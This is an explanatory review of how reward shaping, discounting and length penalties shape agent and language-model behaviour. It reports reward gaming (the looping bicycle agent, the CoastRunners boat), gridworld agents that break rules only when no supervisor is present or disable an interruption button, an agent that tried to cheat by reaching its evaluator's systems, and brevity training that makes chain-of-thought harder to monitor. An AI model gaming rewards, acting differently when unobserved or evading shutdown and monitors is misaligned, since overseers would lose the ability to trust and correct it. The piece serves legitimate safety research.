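In the best-known case, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal (*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*). In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but didn't penalize it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting reward whenever it headed towards the goal.

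In lecture slides on the 1999 theorem, Klassen (2016) illustrates the problem with a row of states. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and a step in the right direction adds 3. A step forward and a step back then total 2 − 1 = 1, so without discounting the agent can collect any amount of reward by going back and forth. With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the row, a step back subtracts an extra 3. The same two steps now total −2, as they would with no bonus.

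A potential-based bonus can still be positive over a single lap. With γ = 0.99, a 10-step loop that starts and ends at a state with potential −20 earns 1.91. Repeating the loop forever earns a discounted total of 20, but going straight to the office earns the same 20 in bonuses plus the goal reward.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested the kind of reward used in the bicycle example, rewarding agents for getting closer to the goal without penalizing them for moving away. None of the 20 agents learned the task, and in test runs they went in loops in almost every episode. A round trip between two neighbouring squares took six actions, including turns, and was worth up to about 2.0 if repeated forever, while reaching the goal was worth at most 1. Agents given the same distance information as a potential-based reward learned the task in most runs.

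#### The boat that never finished

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, although most people would take the aim to be finishing the race quickly. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored 20% higher on average than human players.

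Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, attribute the circling to a shaping reward that was not potential-based. That explains why circling earned reward, but applying the theorem would not have fixed the game without a reward for the race itself. According to OpenAI, the score did not directly reward progress around the course. If the designers had turned the target points into a potential-based bonus and added no reward for finishing, the bonuses would have cancelled out and left the agent with no reason to do anything.

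#### Which bonuses rule out loops

*ViStep-RL* (2026), a paper on agents that gather visual evidence before they answer, considers rewards that depend only on the progress score before and after a step. It proves that such a reward F sums to zero around every closed loop if and only if F = h(after) − h(before) for some function h. To see why F must have this form, let h(x) be the reward for going from 0 to x. Going from 0 to x and back must earn zero in total, so the return step earns −h(x). Going from 0 to x, then to y, then back to 0 must also earn zero in total, so the step from x to y earns h(y) − h(x).

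A reward equal to the current score at every step fails this test. The agent then gets more total reward by holding on to partial evidence without answering than by making steady progress, and the difference grows with the length of the episode.

The test leaves out discounting. With a plain progress reward at γ = 0.99, a step forward followed by a step back earns 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, because the loss comes later than the gain. Repeating this forever gives a discounted return of only about 0.5, so it rarely matters compared with the reward for a reachable goal.

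A designer can also stop an agent from collecting a bonus repeatedly by giving it only once. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that one-time milestones avoid this accumulation but can still change which route the agent prefers. Suppose the delivery robot receives 0.1 for passing a checkpoint at step 10, but going that way makes the trip 30 steps long instead of 20. At γ = 0.99, the discounted return is 0.830 for the detour and 0.818 for the direct corridor, so the bonus leads the robot to take the slower route to the goal.

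### Changing the potential during training

Potentials increasingly come from models that improve as training goes on. The cancellation still works if the software treats each visit to a state consistently. Bahrpeyma gives the rule, which Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012, as a bonus of

γ·Φₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s),

where k counts the steps at which the software may revise the potential. The number that the agent receives on entering a state is then the number it gives back on leaving. If the software instead credited 8 on arrival and charged 5 on departure, passing through the state would earn about 3 each time, and the agent would have a new loop to exploit.

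*Experience replay*, in which an algorithm stores old steps and learns from them again, makes this mistake easy. Bahrpeyma warns against updating a stored step's arrival potential while leaving its departure potential unchanged. Recomputing both with the current potential restores the cancellation, although the learner then faces a slightly different problem each time the potential changes. The theorem doesn't prove that training will converge.

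*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this result to keep improving its potential throughout training, and sets the potential to zero at every ending. *Event2Reward* (2026) also uses zero at the end, but freezes its model of a robot's progress before using it for shaping. A robot that has reached a progress score of 0.95 then loses 0.95 in shaping reward on the last step. With a goal reward of 1, that step yields a net reward of only 0.05, because the robot has already received the rest through shaping.

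Other methods try to preserve the optimal policy when a bonus, such as a reward for exploring unfamiliar places, doesn't start out as a difference in potential. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a method proposed in 2015 for converting any reward into a potential-based one, and 2022 work showing that the conversion can change the optimal policy. The 2022 work instead shrinks the bonus to zero by the end of training, which removes its influence on the final policy but not on behaviour during training.

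Bahrpeyma reviews another approach, which offsets every bonus with a penalty before the episode ends. The penalty is larger than the bonus to make up for discounting. At γ = 0.99, a penalty of 0.111 at step 15 cancels a bonus of 0.1 at step 5 in the return. An agent that circles to collect more bonuses therefore does not increase its return by doing so.

The method in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* lets the total bonus depend on what the agent does. It estimates the task's own return for each action and adjusts the bonus whenever it would make a worse action look better. The guarantee that this preserves optimal behavior requires training to settle on a stable policy. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with very rare rewards, the method kept the benefit of an exploration bonus, while earlier potential-based corrections did no better than no bonus.

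## Experiments with simulated agents and robots

A guiding reward usually helps an agent learn sooner, but it doesn't necessarily make the trained agent quicker at the task. Vasan and colleagues tested this on Reacher, a simulated arm whose fingertip has to reach a target. They compared three rewards. The minimum-time reward was −1 per step until arrival, the contact reward was 1 per step on the target, and the guiding reward was 1 per step on the target and minus the distance to it elsewhere. Episodes ended on arrival only under the minimum-time reward.

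The researchers trained 30 arms with each reward, using the same algorithm and settings, on an easy task and on a hard one with a smaller target. Arms trained with the guiding reward learned fastest, while those trained with the minimum-time reward learned slowest and varied most. But in tests after training, the minimum-time arms reached the target about three times faster on the easy task and twice as fast on the hard one, and they stayed on it longer. Even when scored by the guiding reward, they matched the arms trained on it in the easy task and beat them in the hard one.

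Vasan and colleagues regard speed as part of what designers want, since many robot tasks, such as picking up an object or arriving at a destination, amount to reaching a goal as soon as possible. They also argue that a guiding reward builds in the designer's guesses about how to do the task, which can bias the result. With a reward of −1 per step, the designer specifies only what the robot should achieve.

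The experiment doesn't show that a per-step penalty creates more speed pressure than a contact reward. All the arms trained with γ = 0.99, where the two rewards create the same speed pressure for an arm that stays on the target, if we ignore the distant time limit. The difference in speed therefore probably comes from how well the arms learned, or from the termination rule, which changed along with the reward. Only the minimum-time version required the arm to bring its fingertip almost to a standstill, and arms trained with the other two rewards struggled to do this. The study measured speed and time on target, but not caution or side effects, so we don't know from this experiment whether the faster arms were also rougher.

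Vasan and colleagues also trained four real robots from camera images, with a reward of −1 per step. A Franka arm had to approach a bean bag, a UR5 industrial arm had to reach a red blob on a screen, a Create mobile robot had to find a green sticky note, and a small Vector robot had to find its charger. To choose time limits, they counted how often an untrained policy reached the goal by chance in 20,000 steps, because this count had predicted success in simulation. All four robots learned their tasks, with roughly one to four and a half hours of experience per run. On the two arms, the minimum-time policies were only marginally faster than policies trained on a guiding reward, so the large advantage in simulation did not carry over.

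### Isolating the effect of termination

In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) built two tasks that differ only in the sign of the reward. The agent can alternate between two states until time runs out, or end the episode early by moving to a third. Each step gives a reward of +1 in EarlyTerm+, so the agent should never move to the third state, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so it should move there at once.

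They used these tasks to test imitation learners, which see demonstrations by an optimal expert but not the reward. Averaged over 15 runs each, two of three implementations of the same adversarial method matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. The third succeeded on EarlyTerm− but failed on EarlyTerm+. A biased program would therefore have received full marks on a benchmark containing only the task that suited its bias.

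The five grid tasks that Jena and colleagues used for imitation learning show how strong this bias is when demonstrations favor different behavior. With the always-positive reward, episodes ran to the time limit in every task. With an always-negative reward that contained information about the expert, agents succeeded 83% to 100% of the time and outperformed agents given a constant penalty in every task except the empty room. Good information about the expert can therefore outweigh most of the incentive to end the episode early. In the room with four doors, agents with the informative negative reward had shorter episodes than agents whose reward could take either sign, and chose the correct door slightly less often (93% against 97%).

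A similar problem may have affected a simulated robot arm in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026). The arm had to reach a goal among pillars, and at every step it lost reward for its distance from the goal and for the time taken. In preliminary runs, hitting a pillar ended the episode, and policies trained without an extra reward term to keep the arm away from the pillars ended up colliding every time. The researchers describe this as a failure to learn and did not investigate its cause, but a collision did prevent any further penalties. They then changed the task so that the arm could pass through the pillars with a penalty of 0.2 per step.

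When rewards are positive, ending the episode at a collision discourages crashes, because the agent loses the rewards it could still have earned. The racing drone in *SkyDreamer* (2025) earns reward for progress towards the next gate and for passing gates, and a crash ends the episode. The researchers found that an additional penalty for hitting a gate made learning harder and brought no benefit.

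### AI Safety Gridworlds

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built grid worlds of at most 10 by 10 cells in which an agent can earn more reward by behaving unsafely. They set a default reward of −1 per step to encourage the agent to finish sooner. In several worlds, reaching the goal earns 50 and ends the episode. Episodes last at most 100 steps. A separate performance score, hidden from the agent, also takes safety into account.

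In the side-effect task, a box blocks the direct route to the goal. The agent can push the box down into a corner, where it is permanently stuck, or take a longer route that pushes it sideways and leaves it movable. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives the rewards as 45 for the short route and 43 for the long one, so the short route saves two steps. The hidden score subtracts 10 for trapping the box, which makes the scores 35 and 43. In another task, crossing a forbidden cell saves six steps. The agent's reward includes a penalty of 30 for crossing only when a supervisor is present, but the hidden score always includes it.

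Leike and colleagues trained two algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps on each task. Both learned to ignore whether the box could be moved back, and both crossed the forbidden cell when the supervisor was absent. Leike and colleagues expected this because neither algorithm has a way to pursue an objective it cannot observe.

The tasks have no discounting, but both algorithms used γ = 0.99 to keep their value estimates from diverging. At that discount factor, a penalty of 1 per step has the same effect as adding 100 to the goal reward of 50. One-third of the pressure for speed in training therefore came from discounting the goal reward, and it would have remained without the step penalty.

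Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, tested a similar task without a step penalty, using a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a discount factor γ of 0.996. A standard learning agent still went straight to the goal and pushed a crate into the corner. In another task, it bumped into a person pacing across its path. An agent that was also penalized for changing its ability to pursue other, randomly chosen goals avoided both side effects.

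If the routes to the goal are as long as in the original box task, saving two steps raises the return by only 0.008. But the researchers did not run the standard agent at γ = 1, where it would have no preference between the routes and might still have pushed the crate.

The interruption task in *AI Safety Gridworlds* is less relevant to speed. A cell in a corridor has a 50% chance of freezing the agent for the rest of the episode, and the agent can take a longer path to press a button that disables the interruption. Pressing the button raises the chance of reaching the goal from 50% to 100%, so it would increase expected reward even with no discount and no step penalty.

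A2C learned to press the button, but Rainbow, with the same rewards and discount factor, did not. Rainbow estimates the future reward it would get by always choosing its best action from then on, rather than the reward its actual behaviour would bring. Earlier theory had predicted that algorithms of this kind would learn neither to seek nor to avoid interruptions. To get this result, Leike and colleagues had to make Rainbow learn from the action the interruption imposed rather than the one the agent had chosen. So whether an agent responds to an incentive can depend on a detail of its learning algorithm.

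#### Later tests with language models

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the same worlds into text. They first tested four large language models without training them on the tasks or describing the goal. All four preferred the short route through the forbidden cell whether or not the supervisor was present. In the box task, their average hidden scores were 6 to 10 points below their visible ones. Since the largest penalty is 10, the models must have left the box somewhere irreversible in most episodes. But the prompts didn't mention the reward, so these results are weak evidence about the effect of a step penalty.

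They then trained four smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the reward. Before training, these models scored near the minimum and showed no such gap between visible and hidden scores. After training on the task with the supervisor, the largest model had a visible score of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. Encouraging the smaller models to explore delayed the unsafe strategy but didn't prevent it.

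On an island where stepping into water ends the episode, models of up to 7 billion parameters learned to head for the water. The training method compared several attempts at the same task and reinforced the better ones. Attempts that soon ended in the water lost fewer points than those that wandered until time ran out, so training favoured them. Walking to the goal would have earned far more, and one run of the largest model learned to do so. Heading for the water was therefore a failure to learn the best policy.

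### Varying the discount factor

Other researchers also choose γ to help learning and then measure undiscounted performance. Vasan and colleagues trained at γ = 0.99 but plotted undiscounted returns. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) describes a method that works without discounting but includes it as an option, because discounting gives a denser learning signal and encourages the agent to reach the goal earlier.

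Training a robot on discounted reward but evaluating it on undiscounted reward can hide the effect of the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, the delivery robot's optimal policy is to take the shortcut past the stairs, which succeeds 95% of the time. A designer who sees only the undiscounted score of 0.95 could easily mistake the 5% of failures for incomplete learning and train the robot for longer.

*Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) uses a simple example to show how the best choice depends on γ. One path gives an immediate reward of 10. The other gives 0, then 50, then −50, for a discounted total of 50γ − 50γ². An optimal agent takes the second path only when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. Below that range, the 50 is discounted too heavily to beat the immediate 10. Above it, the later loss cancels too much of the 50.

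They also trained agents on three grid tasks with ten discount factors from 0.5 to 1, and judged them by total reward and reward per step. When agents had to collect 40 scattered items, the best discount factors were 0.938 and 0.969, and the best value rose when the items were more spread out. In a task with small rewards in four rooms and a large reward that disappeared after a time limit, the best value was about 0.992. In a goal-reaching task, values from 0.875 to 0.998 all did well, while 0.5, 0.75 and 1 did worse. So even when success is measured without discounting, training without a discount can give worse results.

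The goal-reaching task also contained 40 lava cells, so it could be used to test caution. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 40, and crossing a lava cell gave a penalty of only 0.1. At γ = 0.992, an optimal agent 50 steps from the goal would gain 0.21 by saving one step, so it would cross a lava cell to save that step. At γ = 0.998, it would gain only 0.07, so it would go around. Total reward is a poor measure of this difference, because even ten extra lava cells would lower it by only 1 out of 40. Counting the lava cells crossed at each discount factor would be much more informative.

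Samiei and colleagues propose learning a separate value estimate for each of the ten discount factors and a rule for weighting the estimates in each state. They train the weighted combination towards the undiscounted return, so a designer doesn't have to choose a single γ. In ten runs through the three tasks in sequence, the agent adapted each time the task changed, although about half the runs favoured unsuitable discount factors in the last task.

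*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counted safety violations at different discount factors in CartPole, a task in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. With ten runs at each of γ = 0.98, 0.99 and 0.995, the researchers found no significant effect on the final return or the number of violations. We can learn little from this result about goal-reaching agents, because balancing a pole has no goal that the agent could reach sooner, and the agent also learned a safety filter that restricted its actions.

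### Time penalties and collisions

Few experiments change only a time penalty or a discount factor and then measure collisions, risk or side effects. *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues, 2019) is one of the clearest studies that come close. They trained a simulated car to turn left at a junction without traffic lights while avoiding another car and a pedestrian. The car earned a reward of 1 for reaching the far side. They varied the penalty for a collision from 1 to 5 and the penalty for each action from 0 to 0.05, and report that a higher action penalty made the car faster but increased the risk.

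Without discounting, an action cost of 0.05 makes saving one step worth 0.05. If the collision penalty is 1 and a collision also loses the goal reward of 1, a rough calculation suggests that the car should accept up to about 2.5 percentage points of extra collision risk for each step it saves. With a penalty of 5, the limit falls to about 0.8 points. In practice, that penalty made the car stay where it was. Bouton and colleagues' plot of risk against speed combines changes to the action cost and the collision penalty, so it doesn't show how much risk the action cost added by itself.

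Their experiment also shows that taking more risk does not always make an agent faster. They trained another agent that could choose only actions from which it had a better than 99.99% chance of completing the turn safely. It had no collisions in 10,000 simulated trips. With only a pedestrian to avoid, it was faster than the ordinary agent, averaging 17.2 steps against 22.7, and the ordinary agent collided in 0.63% of trips. With both a pedestrian and a car, the safer agent was slower, averaging 28.5 steps against 22.2, and the ordinary agent collided in 0.96% of trips.

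*Improving Drone Racing Performance Through Iterative Learning MPC* (2025) provides less direct evidence. Its controller plans ahead to minimize a cost per step plus a cost for control effort, and it took shortcuts to improve its lap time. Cutting corners too aggressively can cause a collision with a gate, so the researchers added a penalty for straying from the centre of the course, which is larger near each gate. A time cost that leaves out the danger of collision would be expected to produce such shortcuts, but the researchers did not measure how collisions depend on the size of that cost.

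*Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varies the penalty for flying close to opponents in simulated races between four drones. A smaller penalty led to faster but riskier flight, and a larger one to slower, safer flight. The researchers chose a value that gave competitive lap times and a race completion rate above 89%. The same setting also determined the penalty for collisions between drones, so they changed two safety terms at once. Raising the reward for speed should have a similar effect to lowering the safety penalty, since both change the ratio between them, but the experiment didn't test this.

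### What small worlds can establish

In a gridworld, researchers can calculate the optimal policy and compare it with what the agent learned. The comparison shows that pushing the box into the corner earns the most reward, whereas heading for the water on the island earns less than the optimal policy would. In a drone race, the optimal policy is unknown, so it is much harder to tell whether a crash was a worthwhile gamble or poor flying.

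Even in a gridworld, a score can be misleading about why an agent behaved as it did. In the interruption task, Qwen3-235B-Thinking had the highest hidden score of the four language models Çağatan and Zhao tested, but it had mistaken the interruption cell for an item to collect. It walked straight into the cell, was shut down, and concluded that it must have picked the item up.

Leike and colleagues describe their worlds as minimal safety checks. An algorithm that behaves unsafely in them is unlikely to be safe in a more complex setting, but passing the tests doesn't prove that it is safe. The worlds also can't show how often saving time does harm in practice, because the designers decided where to put the box and how heavily to penalize trapping it. For a real delivery robot, someone would have to find out how often the quickest route passes a stairwell, and then compare the number of falls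 at different discount factors.

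## Experiments with language models

Language models write text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. When a model answers a question, the state is the question plus everything written so far, each new token is a step, and a special end token terminates the episode. A checker then gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Speed here means using fewer tokens, and stopping with a wrong answer corresponds to falling down the stairs.

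Without discounting, the average return is the model's accuracy. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that nearly all software for training language models sets γ = 1, and that lower values are largely unexplored as a way to keep answers short. The values common in robotics would be far too low. At γ = 0.99 per token, a correct answer after 218 tokens would be worth 0.11, and one after 1,000 tokens would be worth almost nothing.

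### Discounting the reasoning tokens

According to a theorem by Ayoub and colleagues, an optimal policy puts success first and brevity second when γ is close enough to one. To see whether trained models follow this pattern, they trained four models on mathematics problems with and without a discount. They used GRPO, an algorithm that has the model write several answers to each question and then makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely.

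The reward for a correct answer was γ^K, where K is the number of reasoning tokens. The model had to put its reasoning between special tags so the software could count those tokens separately. Tokens in the final answer did not count towards K, and a small extra reward for correct formatting was not discounted.

| Test | Model | Accuracy without discount | Accuracy with discount | Tokens without discount | Tokens with discount |
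|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5 7B | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3 8B | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
| MATH | Qwen2.5 7B | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| MATH | Llama 3 8B | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |
| AMC 2023 | Phi-4 | 51.0% | 61.0% | 1,134 | 716 |
| AIME 2025 | Phi-4 | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1,264 | 800 |
| MINERVA | Phi-4 | 28.5% | 29.9% | 554 | 318 |
| OLYMPIAD | Phi-4 | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |
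| AMC 2023 | Qwen2.5 14B | 50.0% | 59.5% | 737 | 582 |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen2.5 14B | 10.0% | 10.7% | 891 | 700 |
| MINERVA | Qwen2.5 14B | 27.2% | 27.4% | 522 | 437 |
| OLYMPIAD | Qwen2.5 14B | 35.1% | 34.8% | 798 | 684 |

Responses became 13% to 43% shorter. Accuracy changed by less than 0.3 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, and on the harder MATH set. Those figures are averages over three training runs per model. The gains on the competition tests call for some caution because AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, and Phi-4's gain there amounts to fewer than two of them. The token counts cover the whole response, including the undiscounted final answer, so the models did not just move their reasoning there.

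Ayoub and colleagues tried several discount factors for each model and dataset. Among those that matched or beat the undiscounted model's accuracy in training, they reported the one with the shortest answers. They measured final accuracy on test questions, so this selection did not guarantee the result. The results show that some discount shortened the answers with little or no loss of accuracy, but not that every discount would. Where necessary, the researchers also had the discounted models write more answers per question, because shorter answers would otherwise have given them less text to learn from.

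### Where accuracy fell

Ayoub and colleagues also tested a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, on GSM8K, with 1−γ set to 0.0000001, 0.00000025 and 0.0000005. Lowering the discount factor γ reliably shortened the answers but sometimes made them less accurate, which the researchers explain as the expected tradeoff between success and speed.

These discounts seem too weak for that explanation. Answers were limited to 1,536 tokens, so even at the heaviest discount a correct answer kept more than 99.9% of its value. The policy with the highest return would therefore lose less than 0.1 percentage points of accuracy on the training questions. Any larger drop in accuracy must come from how the training works, or from differences between the training and test questions.

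One candidate is the way GRPO rescales rewards. *GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training language models as agents, gives the usual formula, which subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation. If a group contains four correct answers of 300, 400, 500 and 600 tokens, their discounted rewards are almost identical, but rescaling turns them into about 1.3, 0.4, −0.4 and −1.3. If two of the four answers are wrong instead, the correct ones score about 1 and the wrong ones about −1, and length hardly matters.

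So the pressure for brevity applies mostly to questions that the model already gets right. That may help explain why accuracy held up so well at mild discounts, and it could also explain the losses. If a model answers a question correctly 99% of the time and training compares eight answers, all eight are correct in 92% of groups, and in those groups the correctness reward favours only brevity. Training could then lead to a higher failure rate than the return formula would justify. Rescaling can't be the whole explanation, because it alone would give all three discounts the same effect. But training software commonly adds a small constant to the divisor, which would make heavier discounts more effective.

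Ayoub and colleagues warn of a more severe failure, *collapse*, in which a model that changes too fast under discounting learns to stop early and forgets how to reason. To prevent this, they penalized the model for moving far from a recent copy of itself and updated the copy periodically. The model could still move far from where it began, but only gradually.

Discounting the whole response, including the final answer, lowered accuracy on GSM8K by about 0.5% to 1%. The model sometimes left out the tags that the checker needed, or dropped trailing zeros from long numbers. No optimal policy would do this at a discount factor near one, because it would lose the entire reward to save a token or two. The damage is better explained as a side effect of training that favors shorter text in general, without distinguishing the tokens that matter from those that don't.

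### Length penalties and token limits

Designers more often shorten answers with an explicit rule about length. The rule closest to discounting is a fixed penalty per token, applied only to correct answers. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to a 2025 method by Arora and Zanette. A penalty of 1−γ per token has nearly the same effect as discounting while the total penalty is small.

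The two rewards diverge as answers get longer. With 1−γ = 0.0001, a correct answer of 12,000 tokens still receives a reward of 0.30 under discounting, but a fixed penalty of 0.0001 per token would reduce its reward to −0.2, below that of a wrong answer. Applying the per-token penalty to wrong answers as well would reward giving up early.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues compare three other rules. *ThinkPrune* cuts the text off at a fixed number of tokens and checks what remains. *L1* puts a target length in the prompt and penalizes the model for every token above or below it. A *group length penalty* compares answers to the same question, adding the most reward for the shortest correct answer and subtracting the most for the longest.

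| Rule | When a correct answer gains by being shorter | When a wrong answer gains by being shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | Always | Never |
| Fixed penalty on all answers | Always | Always |
| ThinkPrune | Only if it would exceed the limit | Never |
| L1 | Only above the target | Only above the target |
| Group length penalty | Unless it is already the shortest in its group | Only if it is longer than the midpoint of the group's range |

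ThinkPrune's token limit works like a deadline with an undiscounted goal reward. If the limit is 1,000 tokens, a correct answer earns the same reward at 500 tokens as at 900, although aiming for shorter answers makes overruns less likely. Under L1, an answer shorter than the target length would score higher if it were longer. If the penalty for missing the target is large enough, a correct answer can score less than a wrong answer of exactly the target length.

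The group length penalty creates the most persistent pressure. If the answers in a group range from 400 to 600 tokens, cutting one token from an answer raises its reward by 1/200 of the penalty's weight, and if they range from 495 to 505, by 1/10. However short the answers become, the model can still raise its reward by making an answer shorter than the others in its group. The discounting formula doesn't compare answers within a group, but when every answer is correct, GRPO's rescaling gives discounting much the same effect.

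These rules can shorten reasoning considerably. ThinkPrune cut it by 42% on Qwen3-8B and 29% on Olmo3-7B, while the group length penalty cut it by 65% on Qwen3-8B and 75% on Qwen3-4B. NVIDIA's *DLER* (2025) used plain truncation and cut output by more than 70%, with higher accuracy than earlier methods for shortening answers. These models write long reasoning by default, which leaves more to remove than in the responses of a few hundred tokens that Ayoub and colleagues mostly started with. The larger cuts therefore don't show that explicit rules work better than discounting.

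*DLER* attributes the accuracy losses in earlier work to poor optimization rather than overly simple penalties. Its remedies include rescaling rewards across a whole batch of questions instead of within each group. That explanation fits the calculation for Qwen3 1.7B, where the discount was too small to justify much loss of accuracy.

Other designers adjust the penalty instead. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes one method that changes the penalty's strength during training according to the model's accuracy, and another that penalizes long answers more lightly because hard questions may need them. Ayoub and colleagues make a similar adjustment by hand when they search for the heaviest discount that does not reduce training accuracy.

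### Agents that act over many turns

A language model can also work as an agent, for example by searching the web or running code. In each *turn* it writes a message or command, and the environment replies. Liu and colleagues explain that a designer can treat a token, a turn or the whole interaction as one step. With a discount per turn, thinking longer before a command does not reduce the agent's discounted reward. If the whole interaction is a single step, as it usually is when designers apply GRPO to agents, the reward is not discounted for delay, and γ is in effect 1.

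Several recent training set-ups put no pressure on agents to finish quickly, as long as they finish before a deadline. *EPO* (2025) trains agents on simulated household tasks and science experiments with a single reward at the end and no discounting (γ = 1). In *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026), the episode ends when the agent reports that it has finished or reaches a turn limit, and the agent then receives a reward of 0 or 1 based on automatic tests. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) likewise limits the number of turns and scores the result.

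Liu and colleagues varied a per-turn discount while training a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, to guess a hidden number between 1 and 50. After each guess, the environment replied whether the number was higher or lower. Lower discount factors led to fewer turns and pushed the agent towards *binary search*, in which each guess splits the remaining range in half. They give the optimum as about 5.6 turns, the base-2 logarithm of 50, but a perfect binary search would average 4.9 because some early guesses are right. It would never need more than six.

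This is good evidence that a per-turn discount can make a language-model agent faster. But the game also rewards individual turns, and γ affects how training assigns credit among them, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the incentive for speed. Speed also does no obvious harm in this game, because the agent has nothing to break and no work to check, and can save turns only by guessing better.

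In other tasks, checking takes turns too. Suppose a coding agent's first attempt is right 80% of the time, and spending two more turns on tests raises that to 95%. At γ = 0.99 per turn, an optimal agent runs the tests, because 0.95 × 0.99² is about 0.93, which is more than 0.80. At γ = 0.9 the value of testing falls to 0.77, so the agent submits its work untested. If the first attempt is right 95% of the time and tests raise that only to 96%, the agent skips them even at γ = 0.99. With no discount and enough turns left, it runs the tests in all of these cases.

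The same reasoning applies to tools. In separate experiments, Liu and colleagues trained a model to solve mathematics problems with and without the ability to run Python code. On one competition test, it solved 30.0% of the problems with code and 16.7% without. If those were the only two options, and the discount began with the first extra turn, using code would give the higher expected discounted reward as long as it added no more than five turns at γ = 0.9, or 58 at γ = 0.99. Discounting could therefore lead an agent to abandon a useful tool, but only if the tool is slow or the discount is heavy.

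Whether trained agents skip checks for this reason is an open question. Liu and colleagues measured turns and return, but not checking or shortcuts. They mention that other researchers, who use GRPO and so can't discount, tune the maximum number of turns to make agents efficient. Changing that limit also changes which tasks the agent can finish, so an agent that checks less under a tighter limit could be hurrying or could have too few turns to check. Çağatan and Zhao use text gridworlds with both a step penalty and a hidden safety score, which is the right combination to study, but they compare models and tasks rather than penalties.

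Reports of cheating by agents don't show that time pressure causes it. The UK's AI Security Institute describes a hacking test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and at one point ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own test systems. An agent that can't succeed honestly has a reason to do this at any discount factor, including 1. To show that time pressure contributes, researchers would have to train the same agent on the same tasks with different penalties per turn and count how often it cheats.

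### Brevity and visible reasoning

Many developers monitor models by reading their *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers or acts. Pressure for brevity could make this harder. If the reward depends only on the answer and the total length of the output, a sentence that would help a human reader but not the model adds tokens without increasing the reward.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested this on three models, using ThinkPrune, L1 and the group length penalty. They trained the models on 2,223 competition mathematics problems and then examined their reasoning on other tasks. In one set of tests, an observer model received an answer to one question and predicted the answer to a similar question, with and without the original reasoning. The score is the share of the observer's errors that the reasoning removes.

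The score fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings. With L1, Olmo3-7B's reasoning became about 70% shorter and its score dropped from 38% to about 21%. But the group length penalty made Qwen3-8B's reasoning 65% shorter and raised its score from 30% to 33%, so shorter reasoning isn't necessarily less informative.

Most of the losses came from models answering less consistently. The original Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes almost entirely from a patient's glucose level and cited glucose as the deciding factor in its reasoning. After L1 training, it still cited glucose, but its answers no longer followed it reliably, and its score on this task fell from 77% to 12%. Across all settings, changes in the score correlated much more strongly with changes in consistency (0.87) than with changes in length (0.46). The main comparison is with the original models, not with models given the same mathematics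 training without pressure for brevity, so the mathematics training itself may have caused some of the inconsistency.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tested whether a monitor could tell from a model's reasoning that something improper had influenced its answer, with a score of 1 meaning perfect detection. When the influence was a user's political or personal views, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original version, even with reasoning up to 70% shorter. When it was a misleading hint in a medical question, most models' scores fell by 0.1 or less, but all three models trained with the tightest L1 target, 512 tokens, fell by more than 0.2. Qwen3-4B dropped from 0.87 to 0.62. In 40% of the cases where Qwen3-8B gave the hinted answer after training with that target, the monitor found no sign in its reasoning that the hint mattered, compared with 6% before training.

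The reduction in reasoning length relative to the original model, not the absolute length, predicted the loss. Olmo3-7B with the tightest target wrote more than Qwen3-8B did under ThinkPrune, but scored 0.49 compared with Qwen3-8B's 0.83. None of these tests involved agents or used a discount factor.

Earlier experiments gave conflicting results. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDermott and colleagues in which a penalty on the number of words had no consistent effect on monitoring, although the models found a loophole by reasoning in Chinese. This presumably made the word count inaccurate, because Chinese doesn't put spaces between words. Lewis-Lim and colleagues also cite 2026 work by Kaufmann and colleagues, who predicted that length penalties would make reasoning harder to monitor and confirmed this on toy tasks.

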